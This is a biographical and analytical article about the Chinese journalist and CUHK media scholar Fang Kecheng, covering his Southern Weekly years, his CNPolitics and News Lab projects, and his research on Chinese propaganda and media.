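# Fang Kecheng (方可成): journalist, media scholar and founder of News Lab

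## Career: Peking University, Southern Weekly, the doctorate and CUHK

Fang Kecheng (方可成) is a Chinese journalist who became a media scholar. From 2010 to 2013 he covered politics for Southern Weekly, a Guangzhou newspaper known for investigative reporting. He then earned a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. Since 2019 he has taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where he is now an associate professor. He studies who produces news and opinion in China, who pays for it and how the Communist Party steers it. He also founded two Chinese-language projects for general readers, the social-science website CNPolitics and the media newsletter News Lab.

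Fang's work is of interest partly because he was a reporter at one of China's most influential liberal newspapers in the years when it lost much of its freedom to report, and he has since written about that loss as an academic. Shortly before he finished his doctorate, ChinaFile (2019), an online magazine about China, listed the New York Times, the BBC and the Financial Times among the outlets that had carried his comments.

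### Peking University and a count of hurt feelings

Fang took a B.A. and an M.A. in journalism at Peking University. In 2008, when he had just begun graduate study, he wrote a widely shared blog post about a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Officials often say that a foreign government has "hurt the feelings of the Chinese people" when it does something Beijing dislikes. A deputy foreign minister said so that December about French President Nicolas Sarkozy's meeting with the Dalai Lama, and Fang counted the earlier cases.

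He searched for the phrase in the electronic archive of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's central newspaper. He used the context to identify who had supposedly done the hurting, then counted the cases by offender. In *From Doctors to Kings* (2014), an interview on the Wall Street Journal's blog China Real Time, he said he chose the newspaper because it is the Party's mouthpiece and so a fairly authoritative source for what the Party calls people.

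Joel Martinsen of the website Danwei put the results into English in *Mapping the Hurt Feelings of the Chinese People* (2008), a post that Global Voices (2008) shared. Fang had found about 115 cases from 1946 to 2006, involving 19 offending countries and organisations. Japan had the most, with 47, the first of them in 1985. The United States had 23, starting in 1980, when Los Angeles flew the flag of the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan. NATO had 10, mostly over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. India had 7, France 5 and the Nobel Committee 4. Countries such as Iceland and Jordan had one each, for letting the Taiwanese politician Lien Chan visit.

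China Real Time attributed different figures to Fang's count, 58 for Japan and 27 for the United States, without saying which years they covered. The lower numbers are more likely to be his original ones, because Time magazine also gave 47 and 23 when it reported the count in December 2008 without knowing the author's name. Time did, however, give NATO 7, which is India's number in Martinsen's list. The 58 may come from a later or wider search.

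A gap like that can easily arise because the total depends on seemingly minor choices, such as the exact wording to search for and what to count. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, later found 143 People's Daily articles with the phrase between 1946 and 2015. Its earliest example, from 1959, refers to India and uses the single character *shang* for "hurt", where later articles use *shanghai*. Fang's list has Indonesia for 1959 and doesn't include India until 1986. Counts of articles, countries and disputes can also differ, because one article may accuse two countries and a diplomatic quarrel may lead to a week of articles.

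The count also depends on which sources are searched. A blogger called Arctosia thought Fang had counted too few offenders and drew up a list of 42 countries, compared with 16 on Fang's list after excluding NATO, the European Union and the Nobel Committee. But Arctosia also used other state media and statements by Chinese officials, so the two were not counting quite the same thing, and the longer list omits Iceland, which is on Fang's. Fang seems to have recognized the survey's limits, since Time quoted Fang's description of it as "incomplete".

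Even an incomplete count is decent evidence about official language. The phrase was almost unused before 1978, and Fang concluded, in Time's paraphrase, that hurt feelings were an inevitable consequence of China's opening to the world. Taiwan, Tibet and, in NATO's case, the embassy bombing prompted its use. The ranking is less informative than it looks, because a newspaper that writes more about Japan has more occasions to complain about it, and raw totals don't adjust for that.

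The archive is not evidence of what Chinese people felt, because editors and officials chose the words and nobody had polled the public. The Swedish activist Peter Dahlin said on Chinese state television that he had hurt the Chinese people's feelings, in a confession that the China Media Project considered almost certainly coerced. One user of the social network Weibo replied that he was one of those people and his feelings were fine.

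### At Southern Weekly

Fang joined Southern Weekly in July 2010. The newspaper's appeal to a young journalist from Beijing makes sense only if one knows how the Chinese press makes its money. Fang explained this with David Bandurski of the China Media Project in their introduction to *Silencing Chinese Media* (2020), a book about the newspaper by its former reporter Guan Jun.

The state owns both party and market-oriented newspapers. Party newspapers, such as the People's Daily or Guangdong province's Nanfang Daily, are the Communist Party's official outlets. The state funds them, and they go mainly to government offices and state companies. Market-oriented newspapers depend on newsstand sales and advertising, so they need articles that people will pay to read. Southern Weekly is market-oriented, although it is a subsidiary of Nanfang Daily. It started in February 1984 with entertainment,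 culture and economics, and by the mid-1990s had moved towards investigations and opinion pieces.

The arrangement was profitable. By 2000 the paper's yearly advertising revenue had passed 100 million yuan, and its most experienced journalists could earn around 10,000 yuan a month, roughly what the average urban resident earned in a year. The arrangement also had political limits that everybody understood. Zuo Fang, a former editor-in-chief, said that the paper upheld the Party's rule, its current policies, the political system and social stability. Within those limits it could expose corrupt local officials or unjust treatment of the poor, as long as it did not blame the system itself. Bandurski and Fang call this "guarded improvisation", a term they borrow from the political scientist Maria Repnikova. It means that officials tolerate some critical reporting because they learn from it what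 is going wrong, and journalists present their criticism as help to the central government. According to Bandurski and Fang, punishment mostly came after publication, so an editor could weigh the risk and choose to print.

In the Foreign Policy article *Behind the Fall of China's Greatest Newspaper*, Repnikova and Fang (2015) mention two Southern Weekly reports that show the paper at its best: a May 2008 investigation into why schools had collapsed in the Sichuan earthquake, and a May 2010 undercover report on working conditions in Foxconn's factories. Fang arrived at the paper two months after the Foxconn report.

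### The "old friends"

The best-documented example of Fang's own work at the paper resulted from a reporting ban. In spring 2011, uprisings were unseating Arab rulers, among them Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, and Chinese journalists had orders not to discuss the events directly. Internet users had noticed that the Chinese government had called several of these rulers "old friends of the Chinese people", and joked that such friends were now an endangered species, like the panda. The label was safe to write about, and Fang told China Real Time that he saw it as a way to address the subject indirectly. He returned to the People's Daily archive and used the same method as in 2008.

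Southern Weekly published the results that year. Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, repeated them and credited "an enterprising researcher" at Southern Weekly. The total was 601 people, the same figure Fang later gave as his own. Of these, 111 were Japanese, 55 American, 24 British and 23 French. James Endicott, a Canadian missionary, was the first person to receive the title in print, in 1956. Many of the Japanese on the list had helped restore relations between Japan and China, and the list included ten of the 14 Japanese prime ministers who served between 1972 and 1996.

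This count is more reliable than the 2008 one. An editor at the People's Daily told Global Times that the paper calls a foreigner an "old friend" only after Party leaders have agreed, so the list is a fair record of whom the leadership wanted to honour in this way.

The list of 601 names is a poor guide to whom China was close to. It includes few Russians. Zhang Qingmin of Peking University explained to Southern Weekly that the Soviets had been "comrades", which was closer than friends; after the two countries fell out they were neither. Kim Il-sung and Fidel Castro also counted as comrades. Japan has the most names on the list, though it was not China's closest ally. Ho Kilpatrick, in *Old Friends of the Chinese People*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political terms, argues that the Party has the most "old friends" where relations are difficult, because that is where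 they are most useful to it.

Fang turned the research into a book, *The Old Friends of the Chinese People*, which came out in spring 2014. He divided the friends into four groups by period:

- before 1949, mostly writers and journalists who reported favourably on the Communists, such as Edgar Snow, and doctors such as Norman Bethune;
- after 1949, mostly leaders of Third World countries, at a time when China had few other partners;
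- then the people who helped China restore diplomatic relations, such as Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger;
- after the economic reforms, those who helped it into international organisations, such as Juan Antonio Samaranch of the International Olympic Committee.

He told the Journal that he admired the first group most, since they had no way of knowing that the Communists would win.

Fang and Ho Kilpatrick disagree about how usage rose and fell. Fang saw peaks in 1978, 1990 and 1997, then a steady decline to 17 people in 2010. He attributed the 1990 peak to China's need for its friends when it was isolated after the killings around Tiananmen Square the year before. Ho Kilpatrick writes that numbers dipped during that isolation and peaked before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The two may be counting different things, people in one case and appearances of the phrase in the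 other. Still, the disagreement is a reason to be wary of such explanations, because once the curve is known, isolation can plausibly explain either a rise, since China called on its friends, or a fall, since it had few to call on.

Fang said the censors changed little in the book, partly because he had censored it first. Lois Wheeler Snow, Edgar Snow's second wife, was herself an "old friend". After 1989 she protested to Chinese leaders, without effect. She then wrote to Ding Zilin of the Tiananmen Mothers, a group of bereaved parents, and tried to give her money. The authorities intercepted both the letter and the money, and when Snow came to China they kept her from meeting Ding. Fang thought the story was worth telling but left it out before any official had seen the manuscript. He kept only a line in the foreword about some old friends who had "always paid attention to the rights of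 Chinese citizens", which he told the Journal referred to her.

### The New Year editorial of 2013

By then he had left the newspaper, after a crisis that briefly made it famous around the world. In May 2012 Tuo Zhen, a former vice president of the state news agency Xinhua, became head of propaganda in Guangdong. According to Bandurski and Fang, he broke the old understanding between censors and journalists by requiring officials to approve every major topic before reporters could start work. The earlier system may have been stricter than they suggest. The China Media Project's *Why Southern Weekly Said No* (2013) dates a tightening to after 2005, when the Central Propaganda Department began to place reviewers inside important outlets to censor material before publication. Southern Weekly's reviewer was Zeng Li. Tuo moved the control to an earlier stage, before reporting began.

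That November the Party held the congress at which Xi Jinping became general secretary. Tuo's department repeatedly rejected the paper's plans for covering it, and on the opening day Southern Weekly filled its first eight pages with ten short, hurried articles praising the outgoing government. Many of the staff thought it was one of the most disgraceful issues the paper had ever printed.

The New Year issue mattered more to them than any other. Since 1999 its editorial had set out the social change the editors hoped for in the coming year, and for 2013 they had planned a call for constitutional reform. Repnikova and Fang write that under Tuo this was secretly replaced with a text praising the Communist Party. The officials' intervention also introduced elementary factual errors into the printed issue. Former staff published an open letter, journalists at the paper demanded an investigation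 and went on strike, and on 7 January 2013 hundreds of people gathered outside the headquarters with chrysanthemums and placards for press freedom. After some days the two sides settled. The paper would publish its next issue as planned, and officials promised to "improve their methods of media management".

Foreign newspapers reported a battle over censorship. That description fits the protesters' placards, some of which demanded an end to all controls on newspapers, better than it fits the dispute in the newsroom. The Jamestown Foundation's *How the Southern Weekly Protests Moved the Bar on Press Control* describes the conflict as one over how and on what terms censorship should work, and over a return to the uneasy peace of earlier years. Bandurski and Fang take a similar view. They reject the picture of simple heroics and point to quarrels in the staff's private chat groups, but still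 regard the episode as a stand for professional journalism.

Fang was on the staff throughout. What he did in those days is unclear. The 2020 introduction does not describe his own conduct, and it leaves the inside story to Guan Jun, who worked from interviews and chat records. Fang resigned in July 2013 to study in the United States.

### Explaining the decline

Fang first explained what happened next in a Foreign Policy article with Repnikova, published in January 2015, when Tuo was still in office. More than ten reporters then working at the paper said that tight censorship had continued, and a former high-ranking official said that he no longer read the paper. Its price had risen from about 50 to about 80 US cents, while the number of articles had fallen. Most of these sources are anonymous, and Fang was writing about his former employer, but the most damaging fact came from the editor-in-chief,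 Wang Wei, who had written in a trade journal that revenue and profit both fell in 2013. Repnikova and Fang suggest that censorship deprived the paper of its exposés, and that it appealed less to advertisers as its reputation for exposés faded.

Five years later the argument had shifted somewhat. Bandurski and Fang call 2012 the turning point, both because of Xi's rise and because readers and advertisers were moving to digital platforms, above all the messaging app WeChat. That move hurt newspapers whether or not they had been in trouble with censors. China's newspaper advertising fell by more than 30 per cent a year from 2014, and titles such as the Beijing Times and the Oriental Morning Post closed. Since the losses were so large across the industry, censorship cannot fully explain Southern Weekly's finances. Bandurski and Fang accept this, but argue that while newspapers in many countries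 lost their business model, in China political control also largely blocked the search for a new one. Their view is plausible but hard to test on a single newspaper, because the political and commercial pressures came at about the same time.

In a later conversation with his former colleague Zeng Ming, published by the China Media Project, Fang said that Guangzhou had been the centre of market-oriented journalism since about the late 1990s, led by Southern Weekly's parent company. As the company weakened, the city lost that place to Beijing and even Shanghai. He said that in-depth reporting needs money and time, and that the opportunities to do it had passed to lifestyle magazines that the news trade used to overlook. Zeng himself had moved to the Chinese edition of GQ, where he once spent almost two months on interviews for one article about Bitcoin. Many others who were at Southern Weekly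 in 2013 went into public relations for internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

### Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Hong Kong

Fang left to do a doctorate. In June 2014 he was a Ph.D. student at the University of Wisconsin-Madison's School of Journalism and Mass Communication, but he finished at Annenberg in 2019. He must have moved after that June, and his CUHK staff page, *FANG, Kecheng*, lists no degree from Wisconsin. At Annenberg he held a doctoral fellowship from the Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation.

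Michael X. Delli Carpini supervised his dissertation, *Mapping Media Bias in China*. According to CUHK's summary, Fang charted the ideological positions of 31 major Chinese outlets and how they changed between 2010 and 2016, and examined on which issues outlets kept to the official line and on which they had some latitude. The project resembles his blogging in 2008, when he also tried to work out politics from the wording of newspapers, but he now compared many outlets instead of studying one, and used computer-assisted content analysis and network analysis. He also conducted in-depth interviews, which can help a researcher learn why an editor chose a particular word. The dissertation won an award from the Chinese Communication Association. In his nomination letter, Delli Carpini placed it among the best he had supervised in more than 40 years, though such letters are usually full of praise.

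He joined CUHK's School of Journalism and Communication in the summer of 2019. He won the Faculty of Social Sciences' Exemplary Teaching Award in 2022 and co-founded the Chinese Journalism Research Network in 2023. At a meeting in November 2024, he received the Early Career Award of the Association for Chinese Communication Studies. He also won a Top Paper Award there with Taoqiang Chen, who had just graduated from the school's undergraduate programme. According to CUHK's *Professor Kecheng Fang Won Early Career Award* (2024), he had published 18 peer-reviewed journal articles by then, and his mentor Joseph Chan, an emeritus professor at the school, had nominated him for the Early Career Award.

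He has also directed the school's MA in Journalism, according to a Made in China Journal biography written after the 2024 award. That biography and several other pages still list him as an assistant professor, but CUHK (2025) announced his promotion to associate professor in a college newsletter in August 2025, and he holds that rank in late 2026. He is a visiting scholar at the Harvard-Yenching Institute from August 2026 to May 2027. His project there is about the new generation of Chinese diaspora media and citizen journalism across borders, according to the institute's *Announcing the 2026-27 HYI Scholars and Fellows*.

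## CNPolitics, News Lab and other public writing

Fang has written for general readers throughout his career. CNPolitics began while he was a reporter, and the News Lab newsletter while he was a doctoral student. Both were sidelines, and both ran into problems with censorship and money, which he also studies as an academic.

### CNPolitics

CNPolitics started as a newspaper column that censors stopped. Fang told Kevin Lin in *CNPolitics* (2019), an interview for the Made in China Journal, that Southern Weekly's political editor wanted to publish something besides factual reporting. In early autumn 2011, the editor proposed a column on scholarly research about Chinese politics, called *Zhengjian*, or "Political Views". He soon left for another magazine, and Fang volunteered to take over. Fang advertised for contributors on Renren, a social network similar to Facebook, and a few students at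 overseas universities prepared the first articles.

The column never appeared because the censors were nervous about introducing "Western academic research" to Chinese readers and would accept only studies by scholars the party-state officially recognised. Fang says they objected to where the research came from, not to any particular finding. He and the students kept the name, built their own website and opened accounts on Weibo, WeChat, Facebook and the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

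Fang carried on because he saw a wall between academics and the public, which he thinks is unfair because taxpayers often pay for the research. That argument is a little awkward for CNPolitics, since Chinese taxpayers did not pay for most of what foreign universities publish. But much of the best research on Chinese politics is in English, in journals that few people outside universities read, so a short summary in Chinese is useful whoever paid for the original.

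Volunteers write the articles. When Fang edits them, he tries to get them past the censors by framing them in a less sensitive way and replacing some words with safer ones. He relies on what he learned about the limits as a journalist in China. The group avoids certain topics altogether and has articles it never tried to publish.

These precautions failed on Christmas Day 2015, when the group's social media accounts disappeared permanently and the authorities blocked its website in China. CNPolitics lost about 180,000 subscribers on WeChat and 80,000 followers on Weibo. Fang blamed one sentence in an article on Syria, which mentioned that President Assad liked people to call him father, or "Dada". He didn't explain to Lin why this was dangerous, but "Xi Dada", roughly "Papa Xi", was then a popular nickname for Xi Jinping, so the sentence could easily look like a joke about him. Fang's explanation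 is plausible, but he is the only source for it, and people who lose their accounts in China often have to guess why.

The group opened new accounts soon afterwards, but more than three years later they still had fewer followers than the old ones. By then CNPolitics had broadened its subject from Chinese politics to the social sciences and covered more research on other countries. Fang said this was partly because censorship under Xi had made it impossible to keep writing only about Chinese politics. The Syria article suggests that foreign subjects offer only limited protection, because readers and censors both look for parallels with China.

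CNPolitics published infographics that were very popular from 2012 to 2014, and it later made short videos and webinars. It has also run several podcast channels, and for some years it re-edited articles from its website into a quarterly electronic publication. Its translation team produced the Chinese edition of Weiyu Zhang's *The Internet and New Social Formation in China*.

The group has never had much money. It discussed becoming a company, but the subject was too sensitive and Fang feared that commercial interests would affect the content. He would have liked to register it as a non-profit in China, but strict new rules on NGOs made that impossible. It therefore stayed a volunteer group, and in 2019 his best hope was that it would continue to exist. He blamed commercial competition as well as censorship, because a small group with few resources struggles to get attention on social media.

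Fang told Lin that the goal was to reach more people "without compromising or distorting our content". By his own account, CNPolitics does compromise in what it leaves out and in some of its wording. He seems to mean that the articles it publishes should still be faithful to the research. That is a reasonable standard for a site with readers in China, although they can't tell from a finished article which words he changed. It is unclear whether CNPolitics is still active in late 2026.

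### News Lab and the case for subscriptions

News Lab is about the media. In March 2019 ChinaFile described it as a WeChat public account, a channel that users of the app can follow, focused on media literacy. In a conversation with Zeng Ming in late September 2021, Fang (2022) said in *Positive Connections* that he had been running the paid newsletter for five years, which puts its start in about 2016.

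According to Reletter's autumn 2024 listing, Fang wrote the *新闻实验室Newsletter* with Ting Zhang, and it came out twice a week in free and paid versions. At the time, it covered subjects well beyond Chinese media. An issue from August 2024 began with how Kamala Harris, in the month since Joe Biden had left the US presidential race, had gone from a vice president with a blurred image whom voters didn't much like to a very popular candidate who might beat Donald Trump. Another issue covered sexual deepfakes in South Korea. It is unclear whether the newsletter still appears in late 2026.

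Fang brought up his newsletter because Zeng had just launched Positive Connections, a publisher of long nonfiction articles, and hoped to charge for them one day. Zeng argued that subscriptions give an outlet more reason to improve its articles. An outlet funded by advertising gives its articles away, or charges little for them, and sells its influence to advertisers. Once an article is good enough to keep that influence, making it better costs money and earns nothing, so the outlet has no reason, in Zeng's terms, to go from 70 points to 71. With subscriptions, better articles attract more paying readers, whose money pays for better articles. An article also costs the same to produce for one reader as for a thousand. His example was the New Yorker, which, as he recalled, had 2 million subscribers paying about $50 each.

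Fang agreed and called the paid model "totally reliable". As evidence, he said that his own newsletter had worked for him and that subscriptions had proved a workable way to pay for quality content in media worldwide.

The newsletter is good evidence that some Chinese-language readers will pay a writer they trust. Fang called it a little project and gave Zeng no figures for subscribers or income. Reporting is far more expensive than commentary. Zeng's first two articles took almost five months and cost nearly 200,000 yuan, or about $31,000, including salaries, travel and photography. A newsletter by one or two people can survive on an income that would not pay for a single investigation, so Fang's success is little evidence that subscriptions could replace the advertising income that newspapers such as Southern Weekly used to earn. The New Yorker is not a close comparison either, since its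 readers mostly live in countries where paying by card every month is normal.

Fang knew about that last difference and said that China had no decent tools for subscriptions. The payment company Stripe provides them elsewhere, but its model depends on credit cards, which few Chinese people have. With a card, a publisher can charge the reader automatically each month and rely on a steady income.

Zeng thought the problem was more fundamental and that the move from free to paid would take perhaps five to eight years. The big internet companies would probably have to build the payment systems, which would need to be easier to use than a monthly card payment. He imagined a charge that varied with how much people read or how satisfied they were. Readers would also have to get used to paying. Fang wondered whether they already had, because a former colleague of his and Zeng's had recently made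 a lot of money from one paid article on WeChat. Zeng replied that he would call it a lot if it were a hundred million yuan, or if the income were dependable.

The colleague's article is evidence for both of them. It shows that Chinese readers were able and willing to pay online without a credit card, but it was a single payment for a single article, and a newsroom has to pay salaries every month. Zeng's own plans were cautious. He would keep Positive Connections free for years and meanwhile consider selling film rights and even advertising, although he had just explained how advertising discourages good work.

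Neither man discussed what happens to subscription income when censors close an account, as they did with CNPolitics in 2015. An email newsletter has an advantage here because the publisher keeps the readers' addresses and can write to them from somewhere else. Fang started the paid newsletter within about a year of losing the CNPolitics accounts, though he did not connect the two when he talked to Zeng.

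### Interviews with media founders

Fang's conversation with Zeng is part of a series of interviews he began for the China Media Project in 2021. Most of his subjects had left established newspapers or magazines to start something of their own. They had found support in unlikely places, a pattern Fang later described in *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead*. The project published the interviews in English, and the one with Zeng also came out as a Chinese-language podcast.

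The colleague with the profitable article was Zhang Yuqun, who writes as Shou Ye. In *Finding a Niche With Innovative Stories*, Fang (2021) asked him how he had moved from newspapers to *zimeiti*, literally "self-media", the accounts that individuals and small firms run on Chinese platforms. Shou Ye had led the property desk at Jiemian, a news site in Shanghai. A report by his team would get around 10,000 views on the site and perhaps 5,000 on its WeChat account. The people running two *zimeiti* accounts waited for these reports every day, changed the headlines and got about 100,000 reads. Shou Ye twice asked his boss to let the team write in a livelier style, but the boss refused because it was too risky. So Shou Ye left and wrote that way on his own account, whose name is a pun on the Chinese for "property sales office".

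Shou Ye's best-known article is "The Vaccine King", from July 2018. After regulators announced that a company in north-east China had made substandard rabies vaccine, he found the company's name in his own child's vaccination record. He waited for the established press to cover it, but its reports had little effect. He and a colleague then went through the share prospectuses and annual reports of the company and others linked to it, and found a long list of misconduct. They posted the article around noon, and it was gone by that evening. Premier Li Keqiang then commented on the scandal in writing, followed by Xi Jinping, and Shou Ye felt safe. He credits the article with leading to a new law on vaccines, but this is hard to verify because the scandal was already public.

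The episode looks a lot like the old bargain between officials and Southern Weekly, though Shou Ye had less protection because he published without a newspaper's backing. Regulators closed many *zimeiti* accounts at the end of that year.

Fang was friendly but pressed Shou Ye on his style, which borrows from a type of online novel that readers find *shuang*, or "cool". He asked whether this lowered the quality and let in emotive language and subjectivity. Shou Ye answered that the core was still Southern Weekly's kind of reporting, but conceded that his work didn't much resemble news, partly because official policy kept accounts like his from reporting it. At the end Fang asked whether content that neither of them could stomach was more competitive, and Shou Ye said it definitely was. If he is right, quality attracts readers less readily than Zeng's argument for subscriptions assumes, at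 least where articles are free and spread by their headlines.

In *Reaching China's Gen Z Media Consumers*, Fang (2021) reports that Perfect World, an online games company, funded former newspaper editor Lu Hui's youth site, All Now, from an annual budget. When Fang asked why a games company would want a youth site, Lu said it wanted to diversify and gain influence, and did not expect large profits. At its height, All Now had more than 100 staff. It had a few hundred thousand users and hoped for about 10 million.

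Fang also asked about the licence that China requires for original news reporting, which All Now didn't have. Lu said that most new media projects didn't have one either, and called this a sword hanging over their heads. His site therefore presented itself as an information platform for young people and mostly avoided current affairs, disasters and crime. A patient owner could solve the site's money problem, but it still largely couldn't do the kind of reporting that Southern Weekly was famous for.

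In *The In-Between Space of Social Media Vlogging for Institutional Media*, Fang (2021) heard the same point from Chen Di, who made video commentaries for The Beijing News, a licensed outlet, and had more than a million followers on Weibo. Chen explained that a complaint from an ordinary user can be enough to remove a post by someone without a licence, whereas acting against a licensed outlet takes a bureaucratic process. Working under a licence also meant that he had to stay within the censors' limits and his employer's, and that people never quite believed he spoke only for himself.

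When he and Lu discussed objectivity, Fang "couldn't agree more" with Lu's view that writers should tell readers their perspective instead of claiming to be impartial. He pointed to well-known American journalists who had left the New York Times and other outlets to write newsletters, and said people seemed more willing to follow an individual than a large news organisation. This is consistent with his worries about subjectivity in Shou Ye's writing, because a writer can be open about a point of view without using emotive language, and a personal newsletter like Fang's depends on this.

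These interviews are a good source on the founders' thinking but a weaker one on their results, because the founders supplied the figures for readers and costs. Zeng and Shou Ye were also Fang's former colleagues. He later talked to two founders of Plan C, an education project that teaches critical thinking and so has much in common with News Lab. His author page at the China Media Project also includes *Using Podcasts to Speak a New Language*, an interview with the podcaster Zhang Zhiqi, but its questions are credited to CUHK.

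### Comments in the press

In June 2021 Fang told the English-language Chinese magazine Sixth Tone that young people were turning to podcasts because they were tired of the hate and irrationality on social media and wanted "lighthearted and civilized discussion". CUHK's *With Podcasts, a Generation of Young Chinese Find Their Voice* (2021) reproduces his answer. Zhang Zhiqi, whose own podcast had about 440,000 subscribers by December 2022, said that fewer people were reading long articles and that podcasters had more freedom, because when she started in 2019 platforms could scan text for forbidden content at once but needed more time for audio. Her explanation implies that this freedom would shrink as the technology improved. Censors had already closed her first podcast in February 2020.

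He also comments on politics. In a March 2022 article excerpted in CUHK's *How a Book About America's History Foretold China's Future* (2022), he said that Xi's idea of a "new era" was about more than inequality and the very rich, and that the Party considered "a unified system of values" just as necessary. The article then described a ban on foreign textbooks in Beijing's elementary and middle schools. The ban illustrates his reading, but a single policy in one city can't prove it.

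## Studies of journalism and state persuasion in China

Fang mainly studies how the Communist Party persuades people and who produces news now that newspapers such as Southern Weekly have weakened. In most of these studies he analysed articles, social media posts or industry reports, but for the largest study of newsrooms he and Maria Repnikova interviewed dozens of people.

### Studies of texts and online accounts

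*Authoritarian Participatory Persuasion 2.0* (Repnikova and Fang, 2018) examines how Chinese officials adapted to Weibo and WeChat, where users, unlike readers of a printed People's Daily, can answer back by commenting, sharing and mocking. Repnikova and Fang followed 21 outlets and accounts, including the People's Daily, police forces, city governments and four patriotic bloggers, from September 2014 to November 2015. They read users' replies as well as the posts, and about 20 journalists, propaganda officials and scholars helped them identify the trends to look at.

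They found that officials were enlisting internet users to make and spread propaganda, a practice they call "participatory persuasion". Some of the invitations were explicit. The People's Daily offered users who shared one of its posts a chance to win one of 100 Kindles. In June 2013, as rumours of terrorism and martial law spread before the anniversary of deadly riots in Urumqi, the city's official account asked people to upload photographs of "our harmonious capital city". Other invitations were implicit. An app from the Central Party School let users follow Xi Jinping's trips on a map, and official accounts presented him as a family man whom people could call "Daddy Xi". Traffic police in the city of Weifang tried to help a woman find an officer she had a crush on, then told her he was married.

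The concept is so broad that it even covers people who merely read an official account's advice on preserving vegetables. By that standard, almost any use of an official account is participation. The cases where users made something themselves are more convincing. Repnikova and Fang also chose accounts mainly for their influence, so their findings may reflect what the most skilful officials do. They argue that propaganda became more participatory after Xi took power in late 2012, but they have no comparable observations from before then.

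The study also does not show whether the state's methods persuade people. Repnikova and Fang set out to describe those methods, and they found plenty of mockery. When the Ministry of Culture joined Weibo in October 2015, more than 23,000 users liked a comment complaining that the authorities managed what people read and watched, but not the quality of their food or housing. Repnikova and Fang regard such replies as more of a safety valve than a threat, and think officials learn from them. *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism*, a version of the argument for general readers in Noema, concedes that digital governance in China has had "mixed success".

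Later research by others fills some of these gaps. Tony Zirui Yang ran an experiment in which he encouraged some people to report simulated social media posts. According to PoliSciData, they then expressed significantly more support for censorship. Reporting a post is different from sharing propaganda, but the result makes it more plausible that taking part changes people's views. A May 2025 study in the American Journal of Political Science, listed by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, covers over five million videos from more than 18,000 regime-affiliated accounts on the video platform Douyin. It describes a system in which tens of thousands of government workers and insiders produce and spread propaganda. This suggests that the state's own people produce and spread much of the propaganda, but it doesn't contradict Repnikova and Fang, because the study covers only affiliated accounts.

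The Party also uses praise from abroad. Fang had earlier counted the foreigners it honours as "old friends". *Praise from the International Community* (Fang, 2022) examines which foreign experts Chinese news outlets quote in support of the government, and on what subjects. Fang took articles from 31 outlets in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016 and used software to find names within ten characters of words such as "professor" or "economist". He and three assistants then cleaned the results by hand, which left 2,076 quotations from 723 experts in 67 countries.

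Of the experts, 41.2 per cent were American and 11.2 per cent British, and economists were the largest professional group. The American Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz was quoted most often, 97 times, and by all 31 outlets. Chinese outlets also liked experts who argued against their own side. At least four newspapers quoted a retired Filipino economist who thought that Scarborough Shoal, which both China and the Philippines claim, belonged to China. Fang concludes that Chinese propagandists often attack the West but still want its approval.

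This may read too much into the American share, since many of the world's best-known economists work in the United States and newspapers in other countries quote them too. A comparison with the Indian or Brazilian press, for example, would show whether the Chinese press relies on Americans unusually heavily.

Fang removed critical quotations from the data. He notes that they were much rarer than positive ones but gives no number, so readers can't tell from the study what proportion of foreign comment in the Chinese press is praise. He also reports an average of 67.2 quotations per Party outlet and 44.7 per commercial one. These averages are hard to reconcile with his total of 2,076 quotations in 31 outlets, which is about 67 per outlet. The figures fit only if almost all the outlets were Party media, which they were not, or if some outlets belonged to neither group and had far more quotations.

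Some of the quotations may also be distorted or invented, but Fang found this hard to check because the outlets rarely named their original sources. He gives the example of Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand. In 2019 the People's Daily published a glowing article about China under her name. She denied writing the article, which the newspaper had constructed from an interview.

The political scientist Haifeng Huang doubts that propaganda needs to convince anyone and argues that it mainly works as a signal that the state is strong enough to defeat resistance. Fang cites this view but also cites research suggesting that the content matters, including experiments in which people trusted the same message more when it came from an expert. Fang's own data partly support both views. A state that only wanted to look strong would have little reason to seek out Filipinos who reject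 the Philippine claim. But Fang also finds much of the coverage stilted and repetitive, with local experts praising China whenever its president visits their country, which is easier to explain if persuasion isn't the main purpose. Settling the question would require studying readers.

Some online nationalism starts with internet users themselves. In January 2016, after Tsai Ing-wen won Taiwan's presidential election, mainland nationalists flooded the internet with memes against Taiwanese independence. "Little Pink" became the name for what many took to be a new wave of nationalism led by young women. In *Demystifying “Little Pink”*, Fang and Repnikova (2018) examined where the label came from and how internet users contested it during the meme war. They rejected the common idea that Little Pink was a real online movement. According to The China Project's *China's 'Little Pink' are not who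 you think*, they found that most people given this label were not female and rarely discussed politics.

People kept using the label anyway. In the South China Morning Post article *The rise of the Little Pink*, Zhuang connected it with the users who attacked Yang Shuping, a Chinese student who had joked about smog in her home town and praised American freedoms at her graduation in Maryland. ORCA, a research organisation, describes Little Pink as a group led mainly by young women from smaller Chinese cities. Its disagreement with Fang and Repnikova is partly about who counts as Little Pink. Women could lead a campaign in which most participants are men, so ORCA could be right about the leaders even if Fang and Repnikova are right about everybody else. And if people called Little Pink rarely discuss politics, many of them may never have joined the campaign. The label's history is better evidence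 of how people talked about the nationalists than of who they were.

Fang took a similar approach to another popular word, "zimeiti". It began as a translation of the American term "we media", which stood for citizen journalism and a voice for people large media companies ignored. In *What is Zimeiti?*, Fang (2021) asked what the Chinese industry meant by the word. He read 19 annual reports that seven organisations published between 2015 and 2020, and more than 75,000 characters of speeches from four annual conferences.

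The industry talked about zimeiti as a way to make money. One report defined zimeiti as people or groups who create content to "ultimately achieve commercialization". In a survey by Newrank, a company that sells data and advertising services to these accounts, 51 per cent of respondents said they were in the business for money, 28.5 per cent for interest and 18 per cent for fame. None of the reports or speeches mentioned social justice, political participation or activism. Some scholars had hoped that zimeiti would contribute to political change, and Fang calls his findings a "reality check".

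Platforms and companies that sell services to zimeiti wrote the reports, so their discussion of revenue is unsurprising. Fang accepts that the reports are better evidence of how the industry imagined zimeiti than of how it operated, and that some accounts have aims other than revenue. Shou Ye's article on the vaccine scandal, which Fang discussed with him that year, is an obvious example.

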